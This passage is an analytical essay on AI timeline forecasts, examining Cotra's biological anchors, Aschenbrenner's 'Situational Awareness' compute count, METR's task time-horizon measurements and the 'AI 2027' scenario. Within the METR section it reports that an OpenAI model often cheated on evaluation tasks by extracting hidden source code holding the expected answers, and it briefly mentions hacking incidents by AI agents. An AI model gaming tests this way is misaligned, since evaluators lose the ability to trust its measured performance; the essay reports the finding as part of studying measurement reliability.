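| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

Changing the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by 18 years. At the fastest rate, switching from the lowest anchor to the highest moves the date by only 12 years, even though the two differ by a factor of ten trillion. Moravec's forecast had the same sensitivity to the growth rate. The later dates in the last column are probably too early, because spending cannot keep rising for long at the pace of the early 2020s.

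Cotra gave wide ranges for the anchors but fixed values for important growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued two years after the report that this made the model overconfident. The blogger Nostalgebraist had made a related complaint, that the elaborate model mostly repackaged an assumption that Moore's law would continue. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nostalgebraist picked the wrong assumption but was right that one or two inputs could decide the result.

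The evidence on the anchors is less clear. Astral Codex Ten rules out a horizon of seconds because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds but have not transformed the world. In Cotra's report, however, horizon length describes how a system learns, and a system that learns from short examples may still be able to do long tasks. As Karnofsky pointed out, a model trained only to write the next sentence of an essay could write a whole essay by repeating that step.

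Yudkowsky's objection has a mixed record so far. Astral Codex Ten finds that progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed, without the new approach that Yudkowsky expected. But he also argued for an earlier date because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would replace them, and opinion has moved towards the first possibility.

The 2050 median has not been tested, because transformative AI has not arrived. Astral Codex Ten calls it twenty years too late by comparing it with current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Crox's version of Davidson's model gives 2030. It uses much the same method as Cotra's with faster growth, so it can show how her error affected her date but cannot confirm that 2030 is right.

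## Counting orders of magnitude in "Situational Awareness"

Cotra's forecast needed estimates of the human brain's computing power and of how fast effective compute would grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated only the growth of effective compute. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay, he argued that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". His main chart attracted wide attention, and the business newsletter Every covered the subject in *The AGI in 2027 Thesis* "because of this chart".

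### The count

The chart plots effective compute on a log scale against the year. Three OpenAI language models lie on a rising line, and Aschenbrenner labelled each with the kind of person it resembled. He called GPT-2 (2019) a preschooler because it could write a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. He called GPT-3 (2020) an elementary schooler because it could correct grammar and do basic arithmetic, and GPT-4 (2023) a smart high schooler because it beat most high-school students on standard exams. The line continues up to an automated AI researcher around 2027.

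He called his method "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude.

| Source of gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs |
| Effective compute (sum) | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 | 1 OOM |
| "Unhobbling" | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent | no figure |

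The compute row uses Epoch AI's estimates of 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. For algorithmic efficiency, Aschenbrenner relied on data from image recognition, where the computing needed for a given result fell about 100-fold every four years between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar pace for language models.

"Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as one more than 100 times larger. On maths and reasoning, working through problems step by step helped more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would have. On agent tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, unhobbling raised GPT-4's score from 5% to nearly 40% with the same base model. Aschenbrenner thought these gains were roughly as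 large as the other two, but he left them off the chart because he found them hard to put on the same scale.

He expected much of the next gain to come from letting models think for longer. The models of 2024 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), which he equated to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would equal months. Extrapolating from a study of the board game Hex, he suggested that using 10,000 times more computing for thinking might have the same effect as using 1,000 times more for training.

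Aschenbrenner's best guess is five orders of magnitude (OOMs), but he describes the forecast as covering four years, which at one OOM a year gives four. Five fits if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, and runs to the end of 2027. With five more OOMs, a developer could repeat GPT-4's training, which he supposed took three months, in about a minute.

### Old devices and new ones

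| | Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware charts | Aschenbrenner's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity on the log axis | computing speed per $1,000 | effective compute of leading models |
| Span of the plotted machines | about a century | four years |
| Ladder of familiar minds | insect, mouse, human | preschooler, elementary schooler, high schooler, AI researcher |
| How a label gets its height | estimate of a brain's computing speed | judgement of whom a model resembles |
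| What raises the line | price-performance | mainly spending and algorithms |
| Later course | keeps accelerating (Kurzweil) | slows after about 2030, unless AI automates research |

In *Notes on Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness paper*, Rostcheck (2025) objected that the idea was neither new nor unique to San Francisco, since Kurzweil had laid it out in 2005. Aschenbrenner does use the same log axis, ladder and extended straight line as Kurzweil, but he improved the lower part of the ladder, because anyone could test GPT-3, whereas Moravec's animal labels relied on a conversion from neurons to instructions.

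Aschenbrenner's top label has less support than Moravec's. A critic could recalculate the height of Moravec's "human" label from the retina or the number of synapses, but Aschenbrenner offered no calculation for an AI researcher. He put that label about five OOMs above GPT-4 because a similar increase had already produced a large improvement. In his closing chapter he wrote that the question was "no longer about estimates of human brain size", since he could now describe the computers and methods that would produce AGI.

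### A line that rests on spending

Aschenbrenner's line rises mostly because developers buy more computing power, whereas the line on the older hardware charts rises only when computing gets cheaper. He projects this increase for the largest training clusters, measured in NVIDIA H100 chips or their equivalent.

| Year | H100 equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
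| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

"Situational Awareness" projects that computing power will rise 10,000-fold between 2022 and 2030, while its cost rises about 2,000-fold. Cheaper hardware accounts for the remaining factor of five, so higher spending provides 3.3 of the four orders of magnitude. Even if price-performance grew 45% a year throughout, the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, spending would have to provide about two-thirds of the four orders of magnitude.

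Falling prices can raise computing power without higher spending for as long as engineers keep finding improvements, but rising spending eventually reaches the limits of the economy and the power grid. The 2030 cluster would need more than 20% of current US electricity production. After two more years at the same rate of growth, it would need 1,000 gigawatts, twice what the country now produces.

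Aschenbrenner expected a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, because spending on a cluster could not go much beyond $1 trillion and would then grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year. The gains from specialising chips for AI and from using numbers with fewer bits would be largely exhausted. Algorithmic progress would slow as research budgets stopped growing so quickly. If price-performance then improved by 35% a year, the rate he used in his cost estimate, training compute would take about seven years, rather than two, to grow tenfold.

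This slowdown is also his reason for expecting AGI in the 2020s. He once thought it was a fallacy to treat the present decade as special, but he changed his mind because he expected it to bring about ten OOMs of effective compute, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law at its peak. If that wasn't enough for AGI, he thought, AGI might be a long way off. Spending can rise from a million dollars to a trillion only once, which gives him a reason to single out the present that the milestone charts lack. But this argument doesn't show that ten OOMs are enough.

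Aschenbrenner's other route to faster growth is Good's intelligence explosion. He estimated that by 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He conceded that these AI researchers would still need scarce computing power for experiments, but thought they could use it at least ten times more effectively. In *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) expected no intelligence explosion this decade, and perhaps none ever.

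### Whether the gains can be added

Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that adding orders of magnitude means multiplying the underlying gains. If developers use 3.2 times as much compute and better algorithms make each unit 3.2 times as useful, effective compute grows about tenfold. On a log scale, this is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 order of magnitude. Treating the two gains as separate trends works only if an algorithm gives the same advantage at every scale.

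*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the gains depend on scale. Two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain, measured in orders of magnitude, that the paper reconstructs for 2023 levels of compute. They are the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that GPT models use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. The 88% figure depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments, but a footnote by Aschenbrenner also supports a dependence on scale. He puts the gain from Chinchilla scaling at more than threefold at GPT-3's scale and higher at larger scales.

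Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 in a small training run and by a factor of 10 in one 100 times larger. A developer who adopts it and moves to the larger run gains three OOMs, two from compute and one from the method, while one who can't afford the larger run gains only about half an OOM. The sum may therefore be right for companies that keep scaling up, but it can't be used to forecast what happens when they stop. If spending levels off after 2030, this dependence on scale is another reason algorithmic progress may slow.

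The rate of algorithmic progress is also very uncertain. Estimates published up to 2025 range from about 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of 4 to 8 times, depending on the family of models and the measure. One of its 95% confidence intervals runs from 1 (no progress) to 10. The paper assumes progress is the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

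Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. A small new model can match a large old one because its developers used a better algorithm or better data, or trained it on a larger model's answers. In the last case, called distillation, the small model's compute figure omits the compute that went into the larger model, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models.

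The next table shows when effective compute would be five OOMs above GPT-4's, if the count starts in August 2022 and training compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | OOMs per year | Five OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown, image recognition) | 0.2 | mid-2029 |
| 3-fold | 0.5 | late 2027 |
| 8-fold | 0.9 | early 2026 |
| 60-fold | 1.8 | late 2024 |

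Anyone who raises the estimated growth rate also has to re-estimate how many OOMs each gain in capability takes, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily bring AGI closer. If 60-fold is the right figure for effective compute, models were five OOMs past GPT-4 by late 2024, and that was not enough for an AI to do all the work of an AI researcher. Past progress would also have taken more OOMs than Aschenbrenner counted. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Aschenbrenner, repeats the figure of 0.5 OOMs a year for both trends, which makes the algorithmic trend look as well established as the other.

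### Whether a school age is a unit

Aschenbrenner counted about two OOMs, nearly all of it compute, for the step from preschooler to elementary schooler. He counted 2.5 to 4 for the step from elementary schooler to smart high schooler, and allowed about five for the step to AI researcher. The steps are unequal on his axis, and there is no reason to expect otherwise. A teenager's brain doesn't do 100,000 times as much computing as a preschooler's. School ages rank the models but don't measure the distance between them, so they can't show how far above a high schooler an AI researcher should be.

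Critics also disputed the labels. In *AGI by 2027?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high schooler. He wrote that it did some things better and some worse, but very few reliably, and that he would not hire it as a lifeguard or grocery store worker even if it had a robot body. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the same comparison "Leap of Faith #1". Rostcheck argued the opposite a year later, saying that Aschenbrenner had underestimated AI, which by then scored at PhD level on capability tests.

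Marcus's examples are a poor test, because Aschenbrenner was forecasting work done on a computer and said that robotics might take longer. The complaint about reliability is stronger. Aschenbrenner had already called the comparison with people "difficult and flawed" and agreed that GPT-4 was uneven, but he attributed most of its limitations to hobbling. That makes the label hard to disprove, because any failure can be attributed to hobbling that hasn't yet been removed, rather than to a lack of intelligence.

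Aschenbrenner had better evidence that abilities rise with compute, regardless of how the levels are labelled. GPT-3 solved about 5% of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, when researchers released it in 2021. Professional forecasters expected slow progress, but the best model reached 50% by mid-2022, and scores passed 90% within two more years. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* credits his advice to trust the trendlines with "a remarkable track record". But a trend in test scores supports forecasts of future test scores, and the chart included no test of whether a model could do an AI researcher's job.

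Running out of text could also have broken the link between compute and ability. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while a filtered copy of much of the public internet held about 30 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule, a further 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute requires roughly 10 to 30 times as much data. He saw "a very real chance" of a stall, but expected developers to get around the shortage with synthetic data and trial-and-error learning.

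Researchers have since begun to use measures that have units, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to the AI blogger Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It would provide a measured quantity to set beside Aschenbrenner's estimates of effective compute, although nobody knows what perplexity an automated researcher would need.

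### The record to late 2026

| Forecast in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Training compute grows 3.2-fold a year | 3.6-fold in Epoch AI's data |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024 | xAI had one by July 2024 |
| About 300,000 by mid-2025, on the same trend | largest known training runs used 100,000–150,000 |
| About $270 billion of AI investment in 2025, between his figures for 2024 and 2026 | roughly $390 billion |
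| One company earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Anthropic at about $80 billion in December 2026 |
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | yes in mathematics |
| Automated AI researcher by the end of 2027 | not yet due |

Training compute has grown at close to the rate Aschenbrenner forecast, but he took that trend from Epoch AI. Individual models varied widely around it. Counting from GPT-4's release, xAI's Grok 3 used at least twice as much compute as the trend implied, while Meta's planned Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, used about a sixth of the implied amount. The largest clusters were smaller than forecast by mid-2025. Companies were buying enough chips, so the cause seems to have been the difficulty of powering and connecting so many in one place.

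Investment grew faster than Aschenbrenner expected. The $390 billion figure comes from doubling the $196 billion of chip purchases that Epoch AI tracked, based on his rule that chips make up about half the cost of a cluster. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* credits the essay with having "more or less predicted" the industrial build-out. OpenAI reached an annual revenue rate of $10 billion in June 2025, rather than around the start of the year, as he had expected. The Anthropic figure is calculated from Hindustan Times' remark that $1.2 trillion would be a 15-fold increase.

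Aschenbrenner was right about the kind of improvement that longer thinking would bring, but nobody can check whether it was as large as he expected, because unhobbling has no agreed conversion into OOMs. He had guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, might teach it to check and correct its own reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise its R1-Zero model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, with no additional pretraining.

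In November 2026 a researcher at Anthropic announced that he had used Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Such work is far beyond a smart high schooler. But Zvi also found OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent yet less useful in many ways, and a ladder with one label per model can't show both changes.

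Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, lost about two-thirds of its value in July 2026. Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026) quotes him as writing to investors afterwards that many of the predictions had come true, but that "we also learned how wrong we could be". The admission concerned the fund's leveraged bets on AI shares and doesn't address the criticisms from Marcus or Lawfare. Aschenbrenner also has a stake in the outcome, because Anthropic is one of the fund's largest investments and he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive.

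He has since moved his date for AGI slightly, to 2027–2028, according to Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*. He now expects total AI infrastructure investment to pass $5 trillion by 2030. His 2024 projections, with the missing years filled in, add up to about $8 trillion by the end of 2029, so he may have lowered his expectations for spending, although $5 trillion is only a minimum. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming* reports a more specific forecast, that Claude will automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027. This would be easier to check than a comparison to a school age, if there were an agreed way to measure how much research is automated.

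## The task-length chart and the forecasts built on it, 2025–2026

Aschenbrenner's scale of school ages had no unit, and in March 2025 METR proposed measuring AI ability by the time a skilled person needs to do the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% success. On a semi-log plot, the horizons of leading models rise in a nearly straight line from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025.

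### From stopwatch to trend line

The study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These five show the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | write a program that converts data, working out the rules from examples |
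| 8 hours | make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

METR turned the tasks into a trend in four steps.

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted the tasks against the clock, more than 800 times in all. The geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timing.
2. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the attempts as successes or failures.
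3. For each system, METR fitted the curve: success probability = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the task's length, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon.
4. METR plotted each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms.

Models' time horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%. If o3's 80% horizon was five times shorter than its 50% horizon, it would succeed 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks and, by the same curve, 20% of the time on nine-hour ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed on another third, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length.

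The line implied that horizons had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than the horizon of any single model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. They extended the line to tasks of one month, or 167 working hours, and got a central date of mid-2029.

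As with Moravec's forecast, the date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting level. In an example that starts from an older model, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the starting horizon would delay reaching a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. They chose one month partly because new employees often start to be productive after about that long. Like the "human" label on the hardware chart, this threshold is not derived from the plotted trend.

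### What the start year does

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Released | Old suite | New suite | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
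| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR's published figures for o3 range from 78 to 121 minutes, depending on the tasks and the software that ran them. At one doubling every seven months, that range equals about four months of progress, which is small compared with the six years the trend covers.

The growth rate is less settled. The next table shows METR's doubling times for three start years, and when horizons would reach two working weeks (80 hours), a month and a year (2,000 hours) at each rate. The dates are projected from the 12-hour horizon that METR later measured for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

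| Trend since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year | Two weeks | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | January 2027 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | October 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

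In June 2026 Anthropic extrapolated the trend to tasks that take a person weeks. Two weeks is less than three doublings above Opus 4.6's task length, so even the slowest trend in the table reaches it in 2027. For year-long tasks, the choice of start year changes the projected date by more than two years.

Both suites show faster growth after 2023, so the new tasks did not create the speed-up. They did enlarge it, by lowering the horizons of the GPT-4 models and raising those of newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Later models have hardly changed the trend. The writer Dror Poleg reports that METR's fits to results up to April 2026 give doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

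It is harder to tell whether growth is still speeding up. Over so few years, a single break around 2024 would look much like a smooth acceleration, and Nagy and colleagues could not tell the two apart even in a century of data on information technology. Kwa and colleagues suggested that a single break might have come from developers starting to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, since the easiest gains from this might come only once. They also chose not to fit a double exponential like Kurzweil's, because with only twelve leading models the extra constants would probably fit noise.

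### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

The models improved faster than METR could write tasks for them. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but measured human times for only five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered the suite nearly saturated.

Near the top of the suite, small choices in the analysis have large effects. In March 2026 METR (2026) described a mistake it had just corrected, a term in the fitting procedure that made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Other reasonable choices would lower that figure further:

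- Leaving out the tasks whose descriptions are public cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Using other plausible curves cuts it by up to 35%.
- Correcting for errors in the human times might cut it by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure of this. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length.

When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. If there had been many tasks of 20 or 50 hours, failures on those would have kept the curve from shifting this way.

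In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
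|---|---|---|
| count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about two and a half years of progress on the trend since 2019. Adding only one of these points to the chart could make the line bend up or flatten, depending on which one.

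The newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, some of them more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

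### Human time as a reference level

Like Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts, METR's has a logarithmic vertical axis marked with familiar human quantities. But METR measures both the people and the machines. It publishes error bars and most of its data, repeats the measurements with each new task suite, and lists ways readers misuse the result. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

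Estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10^12 to 10^19 operations per second, and no test can settle which is right. Human task times vary much less. Kwa and colleagues found the worst mismatch in fixes to METR's code, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own programmers. At one doubling every seven months, using the programmers' times instead of the contractors' would shift a forecast by 16 to 29 months. That is a serious error, but far smaller than the difference of decades between forecasts based on the low and high brain estimates.

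The contractors' times also matched the AI systems' results better than the insiders' times did. One job took insiders less than five minutes, but models failed at it in all 30 attempts. An 8-hour horizon therefore means roughly what a capable newcomer could do in a day, and is a poor guide to what an employee who has known the code for years could do.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, called human time a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks. He also noted that AI systems fail at some simple spatial reasoning problems that people solve in moments, and quickly do other jobs that would take people an extremely long time. Human time is a useful measure only if such exceptions are uncommon in the tasks that matter.

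Because METR published its data, two statisticians at Berkeley could test this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared these estimates with the human times. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally tall on the chart.

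Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI system without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The steady rise is therefore a real feature of the test results, but a horizon of "30 minutes" is partly a label for an ability score. They also warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again above 30 hours, a range that every forecast of month-long tasks extends into.

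Real work also tends to be messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or having to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Performance improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which gives some support to the measured rate of improvement, but no one tested the messiest kinds of work.

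Human time is a sounder measure than brain compute. A critic can time another person or write another task, and the answer usually changes by a factor of less than 20. But METR's horizon covers mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas brain compute was meant to measure everything a mind does. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time poorly predicted whether AI systems would succeed.

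### "AI 2027" and a curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. One version of the forecasting model behind it extends METR's trend with a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next two take 3.6 and 3.24 months, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 40 months.

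| Growth in horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 20 months | 16 months |
| 1,000-fold | 40 months | 26 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 80 months | 35 months |
| infinite | never | 40 months |

After m months, the horizon has grown by a factor of (40/(40 − m))^6.6. Like Roodman's curve for world output, this power law has a mathematical singularity, but it is much steeper.

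The blogger titotal criticized the model in June 2025, arguing that this curve had little support in the data and largely determined the result. The curve takes 26 months to reach a horizon 1,000 times the 12 hours of Opus 4.6. If AI systems could do only 42-second tasks today, about a thousandth as long, it would still reach that target in 35 months. The thousandfold drop in the starting point adds only nine months, whereas it would add 40 months with a constant doubling time of 4 months. This supports much of titotal's criticism, because the forecast hardly depends on the measured horizon.

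The forecasters accepted some corrections to their model but defended the shape of the curve. They argued that an AI that can do everything a human expert can do has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite, and the curve must become vertical by the date such a system arrives. Kwa and colleagues make the same point in their paper. The argument holds if such a system arrives, but it doesn't show that the curve has begun to bend upward or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before rather than 2% less. METR had fitted a hyperbolic curve to the data from 2019 to 2025, and it fit much worse than an exponential.

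The scenario attributes the bend to the mechanism Good proposed, in which AI systems speed up the work of building better ones. METR has since tried to measure this effect in an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, and published its results in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises them. Since October 2025, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

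Kurzweil's equations assumed a link of this kind between computers and new knowledge, so an estimate with an error range is an advance. It also shows that individual productivity can rise much more than the pace of overall progress. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, while the models improved about twice as fast. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, placed the result several months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027". He added that the speed-up is visible only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models, so the finding depends on dating internal and public models consistently. The result is also a single doubling of the pace, whereas the scenario's curve requires the pace to keep rising.

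The technology author Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion about the forecast the same month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI for real work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly than "AI 2027" or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He concluded that both greatly overstate what AI can do on real research.

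Zvi and Naam could both be right about their own data. An index of benchmark scores can speed up while the length of messy jobs that AI completes lags behind. They also looked at different companies, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because, he wrote, the company had not released enough detail. Naam's measure is more relevant to the claim in "AI 2027" that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers, although four months is a very short record. The measure of Anthropic's models is better evidence on whether the feedback loop has started.

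### The essays by laboratory heads

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. It keeps the language of the older tradition but contains no chart, brain-equivalent level or list of cosmic milestones. Altman wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon, Kurzweil's metaphor, and described progress as a smooth exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential looks this way from every point, as Winston's redrawn curves showed, so this can't explain why the takeoff should have begun in 2025. Altman's dates for the next steps, such as AI systems with novel insights in 2026, are judgements he did not derive from the curve.

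Advocates of slowing AI down have made more use of METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to build support for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. They also cite a comparison with the Keeling curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide, but point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a physical measurement.

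Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. The Indian Express presents his call as a response to security risks exposed by a series of hacking incidents carried out by AI agents. That argument does not depend on a brain-equivalent level of computing power or a count of milestones, and it would hold even if time horizons stopped growing.
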